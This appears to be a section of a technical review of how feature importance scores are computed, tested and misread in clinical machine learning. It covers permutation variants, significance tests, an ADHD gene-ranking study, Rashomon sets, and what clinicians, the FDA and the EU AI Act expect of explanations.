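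### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider understating the importance of correlated features as serious a problem as extrapolation. They point out that in a linear model, the conditional scores of two features with large coefficients shrink towards zero as their correlation approaches 1, so an independent feature with a much smaller coefficient can rank first.

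Their alternative changes each feature in small steps. To score lactate, they sort the patients by lactate and divide them into intervals with about equal numbers of patients. For each patient, they calculate how much the prediction changes when lactate moves from the lower to the upper end of the patient's interval and the other features stay fixed. In the simple version, they average these changes within each interval and add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. This gives a curve of lactate's effect, and the score is the variance of the curve's values across patients.

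Averaging the individual changes first can hide interactions. If lactate raises the predicted risk for half of the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, the average curve is flat. Zhu and Apley's main method therefore links the changes along paths through the data to form many separate curves, then takes the variance over all of them.

For a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. In model A, x1 scores 1, x2 scores 0 and w scores 0.36, half of their ordinary permutation scores. The method thus still measures the model's reliance on a feature, but it uses records much closer to real patients. In tests by Zhu and Apley, its rankings agreed with those from ordinary permutation when the model extrapolated well, and were closer to what Zhu and Apley considered correct when it extrapolated poorly.

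Exact duplicates remain a problem because changing x1 without x2, even slightly, produces values that no patient could have. In Model C, which has coefficients of 3 and −2 for the two copies, x1 would score 9 instead of 1.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested two simpler scores based on local effects and rated them less highly. One gave values and rankings far from the correct conditional scores. The other scored x1 and x2 the same as x3, x4 and x5, as if there were no correlation, which they also treat as a failure. Equal scores are correct by Zhu and Apley's standard, since all five features have the same coefficient. The disagreement is mainly about what importance should mean, which further simulations cannot settle.

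### Shuffling the outcome

In any finite dataset, some useless features get positive importance scores by chance. In *Permutation importance* (2010), André Altmann, Laura Toloşi and colleagues proposed a test called PIMP. It shuffles the outcomes among the patients, trains a new model, computes the importance of every feature and repeats this many times. Each feature's scores from these runs form a null distribution, the range of scores it gets when no feature is related to the outcome. The feature's p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as large as its score on the original data.

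Altmann and colleagues designed PIMP to correct a bias in random forests, which tend to favour categorical features with many categories. Such a feature scores highly even when the outcomes are random, so its score on the real outcomes must be higher to count as significant. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data* uses a modified version of PIMP to choose features for detecting hepatitis C in blood serum.

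PIMP can need many training runs. With 20,000 genes and a 5% threshold, about 1,000 useless genes would pass by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of genes, which gives 0.0000025. Reaching a p-value that small by counting takes at least 400,000 runs. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes fitting a normal or similar distribution to the scores from fewer runs and reading the p-value from it. At such small p-values, the result depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. For exploratory work, Burk and colleagues think it is often enough to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features declared important. *ShadowVIMP*, a recent method for random forests, controls for multiple testing as part of feature selection.

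Shuffling the outcomes leaves the correlations between features intact, but it tests the hypothesis that no feature is related to the outcome. If one gene affects the disease and another is only correlated with the first, both can get small p-values. A significant result is therefore evidence of association at most, and does not show that the gene adds information beyond the other genes.

### Why ordinary t-tests fail at zero

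To test whether a feature carries unique information, researchers might calculate how much each patient's loss rises without it, then divide the average rise by its standard error, as in a t-test. This test is unreliable when the true importance is zero, which is the case it has to handle.

The reason is that importance often behaves like a squared quantity. Suppose a feature's true importance is β², and researchers estimate it as b², where b varies around β with a standard error of 0.1. If β is 1, b² varies almost normally around 1 with a standard error of about 0.2. In general, the standard error of b² is approximately 0.2 times the size of β, a formula that gives zero when β is zero. In that case, b² follows a skewed chi-squared distribution and can never be negative. If researchers use b in place of β in this formula, a one-sided test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of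 only about 0.1%, and it also misses many weak but real effects. With flexible models, fitting errors can instead exceed the shrinking standard error and produce too many false positives.

Several remedies exist, all with drawbacks. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) measures performance with and without the feature on separate groups of patients, which restores a usable standard error but leaves fewer patients for each estimate. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) widens the confidence interval, which makes it valid but too cautious when the feature's importance is near zero. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proposes replacing the t-test with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences in each patient's loss by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance.

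This problem also affects the p-values of Chamma and colleagues, who divide the average score by its standard deviation and assume that the result is normally distributed. They report that the assumption held in their simulations. Thirion, one of these colleagues, later co-wrote a paper that calls t-tests for this kind of score invalid. The simulations are still evidence that the method can work in practice, but the theoretical guarantee is doubtful.

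### Semi-knockoffs

That later paper, *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026), proposes a test that compares two artificial versions of a feature. The method builds the first by predicting the feature from the other features, as in conditional permutation, and the second by predicting it from the other features and the outcome. It shuffles the residuals separately in each version, adds them back, and gives both versions to the trained model. A Wilcoxon test then compares the patients' losses under the two versions.

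If creatinine contains no unique information about death, knowing who died does not help predict creatinine from the other features. Both versions then have the same distribution and are equally likely to give the larger loss. If creatinine does contain unique information, the second version stays closer to the real values and tends to give smaller losses.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the p-values are valid for any trained model and any number of patients, provided that both prediction rules are exactly right. Under the same condition, a related procedure controls the false discovery rate. Neither method requires setting patients aside for testing, which is useful in small studies. In practice, researchers have to estimate the prediction rules, so the guarantees become approximate. For one class of simple prediction models, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that if the feature has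 no unique information, the two versions become more alike as the number of patients grows. They conjecture, but don't prove, that this is enough to control the error rate.

The test was tried on a public breast cancer dataset with an added artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but useless. It found important features with a random forest, a neural network and another tree-based model, and controlled false positives on the artificial feature. Other researchers could easily add such a feature to their data as a check. The theory assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, so the test cannot separate x1 from x2. The test also protects only against false positives. If the model ignores a feature, both versions give identical losses and the test finds nothing.

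### Testing for extrapolation with TRIP

Foote and Krizanc's TRIP, described in the previous section, instead tests whether extrapolation has made a random forest's ordinary permutation scores unreliable. Each patient has two distances from the training data, one for the real feature and one for the added random feature. If the real feature causes no extra extrapolation, it should not matter which distance belongs to which feature. The test therefore repeatedly swaps the two distances at random within patients and counts how often the average difference is as extreme as the original.

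In simulations, features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values around 0.0001. With a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.75, and the scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc advise against a fixed cut-off of 0.05, because mild extrapolation can still reorder features with similar scores. TRIP also detected the two features on the circle, which a correlation check would have missed.

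Foote and Krizanc judge the test by treating conditional permutation scores as correct and any amount by which ordinary scores exceed them as inflation. This overstates the problem, because the two scores can differ even when a model extrapolates perfectly. A linear model with the right coefficients does so, yet the ordinary score of x1 in model A still exceeds the conditional one by 2ρ² because x2 shares information with x1. TRIP's distances don't depend on this comparison, so a low p-value is still evidence of extrapolation, but it doesn't measure how wrong the score is.

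In data from prostate cancer patients and healthy people, they first reduced the 630 most variable genes to seven combined features. Ordinary and conditional scores differed most for three of these features, which also had the lowest p-values and the strongest correlations with the rest. The test set had only 34 cases, so this is weak support for using TRIP on gene data.

### Matching the score to the question

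The conditional scores of features in a correlated group can all be zero, so the group needs its own score, which grouped permutation provides. If the group is also correlated with other features, researchers can measure its unique information by predicting the whole group from those features and shuffling the residuals together.

| Question | Score | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| How much would errors in this feature harm this model? | Ordinary permutation | Shuffled values resemble the errors of interest |
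| How strongly does this model respond to the feature near real patients? | Accumulated local effects | Small steps stay close to the data; no exact duplicates |
| Is the feature associated with the outcome at all? | PIMP | The model can detect the association; enough training runs; correction for the number of features |
| What does the feature add to all the others? | Conditional permutation, with semi-knockoffs as a significance test | Accurate prediction of the feature from the others; realistic replacement values; a model that uses the available information |
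| How much does this model rely on a correlated group? | Permutation of the whole group together | Groups chosen in advance; little correlation with features outside the group |
| What does a correlated group add to the other features? | Conditional permutation of the whole group, or retraining without it | Groups chosen in advance; accurate prediction of the group from the other features, or equally good training of both models |

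## Why rankings differ between methods, training runs and cohorts

A published gene list usually comes from one score, one trained model and one group of patients. Changing any of these can change the list. Sometimes the new list is as valid as the old one, because the scores measure different things or the models use different features. In other cases, the difference comes from noise or a fault in the analysis.

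### Three rankings of genes in ADHD

*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) compared attention weights, permutation importance and SHAP on the same trained networks. The data were measurements of gene activity in blood from 76 people, 39 of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The group included 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had the diagnosis.

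Ali divided the participants into five groups, keeping twins together, and trained a graph attention network five times, each time holding back a different group for testing. In each round, Ali used only the training participants to select the 300 genes whose activity varied most and to find pairs with correlated activity. These pairs and known protein associations formed the graph's edges. A gene's attention score was the average weight on its edges.

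| Rankings compared | Rank correlation over 475 genes | Genes shared by the top 20s |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and permutation importance | −0.35 | 0 |
| Attention and SHAP | −0.22 | 0 |
| Permutation importance and SHAP | 0.27 | 2 |

Ali considers the negative correlations the study's most important finding and concludes that attention weights alone are not evidence of which genes matter biologically.

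The top-20 lists add little to this. Two random lists of 20 from 475 genes would share 0.84 genes on average, and three such lists would have about a 3% chance of sharing any gene. No gene appears in all three lists, as expected if the rankings were unrelated.

Ali also reports stronger negative correlations, −0.57 and −0.41, among each method's top 100 genes. Selecting only top genes can itself create a negative correlation, because a gene near the top of one list is usually lower on the other. If two rankings were unrelated, the correlation among genes in the top 100 of at least one of them would be about −0.58. The correlations across all 475 genes are more reliable evidence.

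### Shuffling the diagnoses to test the whole model

A model's feature ranking is weak evidence about a disease if the model has learned nothing about the disease. To test whether a network had learned anything, Ali shuffled the diagnoses among the participants, trained the network on the shuffled diagnoses and measured how well it predicted them in the held-out groups. Over 150 shuffles, the average AUROC was 0.613. Ten networks trained on the true diagnoses averaged 0.644, and 49 of the 150 shuffled runs did at least as well (p = 0.327). Networks trained on the true diagnoses therefore did not clearly perform better than those trained on shuffled ones.

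A network's AUROC rises and falls during training, and the shuffled runs scored well above 0.5 because Ali kept the version that did best on the held-out group, which had only about 15 people. With so few people, the best of many results will often look good by luck. A reader who compared 0.644 with 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the network had learned something. Selecting the version this way may also explain part of the network's apparent advantage over five conventional models, which scored between 0.37 and 0.53 on a split where the network scored 0.67.

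This test evaluates the whole model, whereas PIMP uses shuffled outcomes to evaluate single features. For this test, researchers have to repeat every step that used the true outcomes, this time with the shuffled ones. If they pick the genes that differ most between patients and healthy people before shuffling the diagnoses, the real run has an advantage over the shuffled runs because the genes were chosen using its diagnoses. Ali could keep the same genes in every run because the selection depended only on how much their activity varied.

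If the networks learned only noise, all three rankings may still describe them correctly. A network that has memorised chance patterns in its training data relies on some genes more than others, and SHAP can identify those genes. Permutation importance on new patients should then be near zero for every gene, so their order would be mostly chance. A correlation of only 0.27 between the two methods would then be unsurprising. The study therefore cannot show that attention missed the genes involved in ADHD, since there may have been none for any method to find.

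Noise is a less convincing explanation for the negative correlations, because unrelated rankings should have a correlation near zero. Ali suggests that attention may have followed the total amount of RNA in a sample or the connections in the graph. The graph's connections are a plausible explanation because averaging the weights favours genes in sparse parts of the graph, as in the earlier example of genes A and B. Shuffling a gene with many neighbours, however, can change the representations of many other genes, so such a gene could rank low by average attention and high by the other two methods. The equal-weights control described earlier would test this.

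Blood may still contain a signal of ADHD even though the network failed the shuffled-label test. Ali estimates that the study had about a 49% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, and that 159 participants would raise this to 80%. These estimates assume a true AUROC of 0.624, the network's average over 20 ways of dividing the participants. Choosing the best stopping point inflated that average too, so the study would probably need more than 159 participants.

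A ranking from a model that fails can still be worth examining. A hospital that already uses the model needs to know what it relies on, even if that is noise. TabPFN-Wide's attention weights also identified planted features when its predictions were no better than guessing. The researchers could check that ranking because they knew which features they had planted. Researchers studying real patients usually have no such check, so they should require the model to beat the shuffled runs before they interpret its ranking biologically.

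### Methods that measure different things

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* studied transformers that predict age from 72 blood and clinical measurements. The data covered about 15,900 people, and the models explained about 69% of the variation in age. For each of nine network depths, the researchers trained three networks from different random starting values and ranked the features by attention rollout and by an approximation of SHAP. The rankings disagreed in ways that noise cannot explain.

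Rollout rankings from different training runs had average correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80, and SHAP rankings were more stable. Yet the correlation between the two methods was close to zero at every depth. If random differences between runs had caused this, each method's rankings would also have varied widely from run to run. The two scores must therefore measure different properties of the networks, as expected, since rollout omits the value vectors.

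The two methods agreed much more at the top of their lists. On average, they shared 50% to 78% of their top six features, depending on depth, compared with about 8% for random lists. A paper that printed only the top six would make the methods seem to agree. Rollout also gave most features nearly equal scores, so small differences decided much of its order.

Stability across training runs helps separate noise from real differences between methods, but it is not evidence that a ranking is faithful to the model. For example, ranking features by their variance gives the same result in every run because it never uses the model.

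### Why agreement does not prove faithfulness

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, and they can also agree for reasons that tell us little about whether their explanations are right. Jain and Wallace had argued that attention should agree with other measures of importance if it explains predictions. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested this standard by comparing attention with five established methods on five text datasets.

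In a transformer, almost none of the methods agreed. Even two methods that both approximate SHAP values had a Kendall's τ of only 0.04 to 0.18. Methods that share most of their calculation agreed most. For example, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP based on it had a τ of 0.39 to 0.55 in the transformer and 0.65 to 0.97 in a recurrent network.

Neely and colleagues also point out that correlations over full rankings can hide similarities that readers would notice. In one film review, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but their average τ was 0.01. They doubt that each prediction has a single ideal ranking, and recommend that researchers stop using agreement to evaluate attention. Instead, they suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition, alongside other tests. On its own, the human check would measure plausibility.

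*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) defends a more limited use of agreement, arguing that two methods that work differently but give similar results are probably "similarly (un)faithful". This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether both are right or both are wrong. It also applies to fewer pairs of methods than it might seem. For a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients can reduce to the same formula, and their agreement then adds no evidence. Extrapolation can also distort permutation importance and interventional SHAP in the same way.

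### Equally accurate models that use different features

Two rankings from the same method can differ because they describe different models. Fisher and colleagues deal with this by considering every model of a chosen type whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range of a feature's permutation importance within the set:

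from min MR(f) to max MR(f), over all models f with loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε

Here MR(f) is the ratio form of permutation importance, in which 1 means no reliance.

The earlier example with duplicate features shows why the range is useful. The outcome is x1 + 0.6w plus noise, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. Suppose the noise has variance 1, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 1. We accept any linear model whose coefficients are between 0 and 1 and whose error is at most 1.1.

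| Feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| x2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| w | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| x1 and x2 shuffled together | 2.24 | 3.39 |

Every accurate model relies on w and on at least one of the two copies, but it can ignore the other. A ranking from a single model could therefore put any of the three features first. In a study like Ali's, the set of accurate models may include one that uses none of the genes, which would make the lowest reliance 1 for every gene.

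The range of a feature's importance scores depends on which models one considers. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) reports a task in which most near-optimal decision trees gave one feature either almost no importance or almost the highest possible. When the set also included other kinds of models, most of them gave it a moderate score. Fisher and colleagues described computing the exact range for neural networks as an open problem.

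Researchers can instead retrain a network many times, as in the study of 1,000 LSTMs, and report how much each score varies. Retraining may miss the most extreme scores, and the measured variation depends on what they change between runs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing a network's starting values generally reduced the overlap between explanations more than changing the order of the training data. According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), earlier work on gene activity had shown that equally accurate models select different genes, and that the choice of optimiser or penalty can change the selection without a matching change in accuracy.

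### Small samples and different patients

Gene lists can change even without machine learning. Ali also compared each gene's activity between people with and without ADHD using t-tests, once with all 76 participants and once with the 44 who were not twins. Only two genes were in the top 20 both times, although the 44 were part of the 76. No gene was significant in either analysis after correction for the number of tests.

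Small samples also affect which genes are available for ranking. Any two of Ali's training sets shared about three quarters of their participants, and each round selected 300 genes, yet the five rounds together selected at least 475 different genes. IFITM3, which earlier research had suggested as a candidate, was selected in only one round. A gene can be missing from a list just because its activity varied slightly less than another's in that group of people.

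Larger samples would reduce these differences, but cohorts may also differ in the disease itself. Ali cites genetic evidence that childhood, persistent and late-diagnosed ADHD may have partly different biology. If so, two large cohorts with different mixtures of these forms could produce different gene lists that are both correct.

### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test participants influences a model's training, and it commonly happens when researchers choose genes. Suppose they measure 20,000 genes unrelated to a disease in 76 people and keep the 300 that differ most between patients and healthy people. If they divide the participants into training and test groups only afterwards, the 300 genes will tend to differ in the test group too, because its data were used to select them. The model will look accurate, and its top genes will appear to separate patients from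 healthy people. To prevent this, researchers have to repeat the selection within each training group.

Ali compared the final analysis with an earlier version that had allowed twins to be divided between the training and test sets, let test participants influence the choice of genes, and matched some RNA measurements to the wrong genes. In the earlier version, five genes from previous research were closely connected in the attention network in four or five of the five rounds, and removing candidate genes consistently lowered the AUROC. After the corrections, only one of the five, RSAD2, was still in the network, in two rounds, and removing it raised the AUROC. Overall accuracy changed much less than the gene list, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

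Ali made the corrections together, so the comparison cannot show how much each one mattered. Ordinary variation between training runs may also have contributed. The effect of separating twins is especially hard to predict because the twins in each pair have opposite diagnoses. A network that recognised the twin of someone in its training data would therefore tend to predict the wrong diagnosis.

### Averaging models before explaining them

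When rankings vary between training runs, researchers can train several models and either average their importance scores or average their predictions and compute each feature's importance for the combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that the combined model gives better estimates for some scores but makes little difference for others.

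The benefit is large for scores that compare separately trained models, such as the rise in error after retraining without a feature. Each model has some extra error from imperfect training, and these errors need not cancel in the comparison. Averaging the scores leaves this problem in place, while averaging the predictions reduces the extra error itself. For B models whose outputs have a correlation of ρ, they derive

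error using the combined model ≈ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B) × error using averaged scores

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the combined model would have 55% of the error of a single model. The formula leaves out the error from testing on a limited number of patients and assumes that errors shared by all the models cancel.

In simulations, combining models clearly improved their predictions but barely improved the permutation importance scores. Permutation importance compares a model's predictions before and after shuffling a feature's values, so much of the error that combining models would remove already cancels. Conditional permutation importance also gained little. For integrated gradients, averaging the models' attributions gives the same result as explaining the averaged model, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

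Paillard and colleagues then used data from 46,382 UK Biobank volunteers to predict body mass index from 50 blood proteins selected from 2,922. A combination of ten models explained 62% of the variation, compared with an average of 54% for single models. With the combined model, two insulin-related proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, were important according to the retraining score. With averaged scores, the error bars for both proteins largely overlapped zero. Both have known links to body fat, which makes the combined model's result plausible, but their true importance is unknown.

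A test on 572 breast tumours used ten genes that earlier studies had linked to tumour subtypes and 40 genes whose values the researchers had shuffled among patients, which made it clearer which genes should rank high. The combined model ranked the ten genes nearer the top. This task is easier than finding relevant genes in ordinary data, because shuffling also removed any correlation between the 40 genes and the ten. In the simulations, combined models also produced more similar rankings when the researchers changed the training cases.

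The features in the main simulations had correlations of at most 0.3. When features are exact duplicates, the choice between the two approaches can matter even for permutation importance. For example, if x1 and x2 are duplicates, one model could predict x1 + 0.6w and another x2 + 0.6w.

| Approach | x1 | x2 | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two models' scores | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Score the averaged model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |

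Feature w ranks last with one approach and first with the other. Neither approach gives the joint score of 2 for x1 and x2, which requires grouped permutation.

Combining models also produces a ranking that describes the models as a group rather than any one of them. This is rarely a problem for a researcher looking for genes, who isn't interested in any particular network, but a hospital that uses only one of the ten networks needs that network's own ranking.

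## What clinicians are asked to check

Before a hospital adopts a model, developers usually ask clinicians to confirm that its feature ranking makes medical sense. Once the model is running, clinicians may also see the features behind each patient's prediction, so that they can notice errors. They know things that developers often don't, such as when staff record a value and how they treat the patients who have it. However, a ranking that makes medical sense can still be an inaccurate description of the model.

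### How the reviews work

Dash, Patil and colleagues (2026) carried out a typical review before deployment in *Artificial intelligence for early endometrial cancer diagnosis using multimodal clinical data*. They trained a network on tissue slides and clinical records from 529 patients to distinguish early (stage I or II) from advanced (stage III or IV) cancer of the womb lining. Among the clinical features, tumour stage, tumour grade and age influenced the predictions most. Dash and colleagues regard this match with medical knowledge as a strong indication that the predictions are medically understandable. Two experts also rated a sample of the tissue-slide heatmaps and judged most clinically relevant or partially relevant.

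The comparison with medical knowledge could hardly have failed. Doctors already use all four of the named clinical inputs (age, stage, grade and tumour subtype) to judge how serious the cancer is, so any ranking of them would have looked sensible.

Asking why stage was an input would have made the review more useful. The network had to predict whether the stage was I–II or III–IV, so a model given the stage already has the answer. Dash and colleagues say the ranking does not mean the model merely repeats the staging criteria, but their clinical-only model had an AUROC of 0.81, while a simple rule based on stage would score 1. Either the model did not receive stage in the form they describe, or it failed to use it properly. Both possibilities cast doubt on a ranking with stage at the top.

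*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) scores models for hospital tables on 25 properties. One of these, Feature Importance Clarity, covers both how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether experts would expect those features. In the paper's example, a model for iron deficiency deserves more trust if it ranks haemoglobin and ferritin highest than if it relies on a feature with no clear clinical rationale.

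This example has the same weakness as the cancer study. Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and doctors test for it to detect iron deficiency. A screening model is most useful for patients who have not had this test. One study that Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite used routine records from 211,486 patients to predict who had low ferritin. If ferritin itself had topped that model's ranking, experts would have found the result familiar, but it would have been a sign of data leakage.

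The framework's published scores are based on each model's design features, not on comparing rankings with expert opinion. Each model starts with 10 points for every property and loses points for design features it lacks. For Feature Importance Clarity, the only relevant design feature is whether the model offers explanation tools. The same feature determines the score for a separate property, how accurately explanations represent the model's behaviour. SAINT, a network that uses attention between features and between patients, was the only one of eight models in the iron deficiency comparison to receive full marks for interpretability. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues call the scores estimates and leave direct measurement to future work.

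*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen may soon fall too low, trained on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Next to each risk estimate, the display shows which features raise that patient's risk and which lower it. The anaesthetist can check these features against the patient and the equipment. If the warning depends mainly on a reading from a sensor that has slipped, for example, the anaesthetist has good reason to doubt it.

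### Problems that clinicians can catch

Clinicians are well placed to notice features that staff record only after the outcome occurs or a doctor suspects it. A doctor knows that an "antibiotic order" often means a colleague has already diagnosed an infection, which a developer may miss among hundreds of columns. In the ovarian cancer study described at the beginning, a surgeon would have recognised that "laparoscopic biopsy only" largely reveals how much tumour remained.

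Clinicians can also recognise proxies for a hospital or a treatment, such as scanner sites and blood pressure drugs. A model that relies on such features can be accurate where its developers trained it but fail at a hospital that refers patients differently.

The most dangerous problems are patterns that hold in the data but would be unsafe to act on. The best-known example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly to help hospitals decide whom to treat at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model with readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could explain this pattern, since hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment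 brought their death rate below that of other patients.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, compared with 10% of those without asthma. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and only 5% of them die, an accurate model will predict a low risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital then uses the model to send low-risk patients home, those with asthma will lose the treatment that made their risk low, and their death rate could rise to 20% or more.

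Testing the model on new patients would not reveal this problem, because those patients would have received the same intensive care. Tests of faithfulness would not reveal it either, because a ranking that includes asthma describes the model correctly, and removing asthma from a patient's record would change the prediction as expected. Only someone who knows how hospitals treat these patients could see the danger.

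However, the doctors might not have noticed the problem from a plain ranking of features. Asthma is a lung disease, so it looks reasonable on a list of important features for pneumonia. The doctors became concerned because the rule also gave the direction of the effect. Permutation importance and raw attention weights don't give a direction, so reviewers relying on either could have approved the model.

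The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned the asthma rule and other dangerous ones that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph, and found the asthma pattern again. Experts can correct or remove a graph in such a model. Deleting the asthma column before training is less reliable, because a model could learn the same pattern from prescriptions for inhalers.

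### Problems that clinicians can miss

Clinicians cannot tell whether a list of important variables describes the model just by recognizing the variables. Suppose a developer ranks patient variables by their correlation with death and presents the ranking as an explanation of a neural network. The list will probably contain lactate, creatinine and age, and doctors will probably approve it, although the developer never used the network to produce it. The attention weights on DeYoung and colleagues' clinical trial reports were also plausible, but there was no evidence that they were faithful to the model.

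A list of top-ranked features can also hide a problem because correlated features dilute each other's scores. If ten medication and nursing records all indicate that a patient has moved to intensive care, they may all fall outside the top ten. Clinicians would then approve a list of ordinary laboratory values without learning that the model relies mostly on earlier treatment decisions.

The opposite mistake is to reject a faithful list because it looks strange. An unfamiliar feature may mean that the scoring method has failed, that the model has learned something false, or that it has found a previously unknown relation. A clinician cannot tell which from how the list looks. In the earlier blood pressure example, a doctor might reject age although the model was right to use it.

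If the strange list shows that the model has learned something false, the developers should correct the model. It is often easier to try other scoring methods until the list looks right, but that leaves the fault in place and makes it harder to find. Training attention to match marked evidence, as in the medical coding study, can have a similar effect.

### What the FDA asks developers to supply

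A 2016 US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it last reissued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the legal condition in other ways.

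To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers supply:

1. the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
2. the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
3. a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, so that professionals can judge whether it suits their own patients;
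4. relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the input.

These recommendations do not mention feature rankings. The FDA comes closest when it says that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to a patient. Its examples include matching the patient's data to practice guideline criteria and comparing them with a reference database. A list of the features behind a prediction might serve the same purpose for a neural network, but only if it is faithful. Otherwise, the professional would be reviewing something other than the basis of the software's recommendation. The recommendations call for evidence that the algorithm works, and suggest that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of its output, but they include no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

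Many of the models discussed so far would not qualify for the exemption, whatever explanation they provided. Software that analyses medical images, including tissue slides, remains a device. So does software that looks for genetic variants in sequencing data or interprets their clinical relevance. But software that takes the result of an authorised genetic test and lists approved treatments can qualify.

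The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because it thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions under time pressure. A long-term estimate of heart disease risk from ordinary clinical data might therefore avoid device regulation, while a prediction for the next 24 hours would not. Explanations of urgent warnings, such as those for low blood oxygen, may still help clinicians, but they do not exempt the software.

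### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, which include the EU's two medical device regulations. A system can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

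Article 13, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect its performance. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A developer could use a feature ranking for this, but the article does not require one.

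Article 14 requires developers to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" but doesn't name any or set a standard for their faithfulness. But a developer who supplies an unfaithful ranking may make it harder for a doctor to interpret the output correctly.

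Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets patients and other affected people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system from Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could not do this with a list of ten features alone, because the list would not explain what the hospital decided or how it used the model. The right does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I.

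As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most medical AI that counts as a device will fall under the later date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, also provides for the Commission to limit some duties where product laws already offer equivalent protection, so the requirements for medical devices may still change.

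Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement does not cover its part of the Act. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether patients can use the right before then.

Hospitals may also keep older systems that never have to meet the new rules. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

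### Dividing the work between developers and clinicians

Neither the FDA's recommendations nor these three articles explain how to test a ranking. The technical tests described earlier require access to the model and its data but little medical knowledge, so developers should complete them before consulting clinicians. Clinicians can then concentrate on questions that require knowledge of patients and hospitals.

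| Developers report first | Clinicians then judge |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new patients, by hospital, compared with models trained on shuffled outcomes | Whether the patients and their treatment resemble those at their own hospital |
| The time at which each feature becomes available, compared with the time of the prediction | Whether staff really record it by then, and what prompts them to do so |
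| A deletion test against random rankings, with more than one filler value | No clinical question; if the ranking fails, the review should wait |
| How much the ranking changes when the model is retrained | Whether the features that stay near the top could be proxies for treatment or for a hospital |
| Joint scores for groups of correlated features | Whether the features in a group reflect the same disease process or the same clinical decision |
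| The direction of each important effect, over the range of values in real patients | Whether it would be safe to act on predictions that depend on it |

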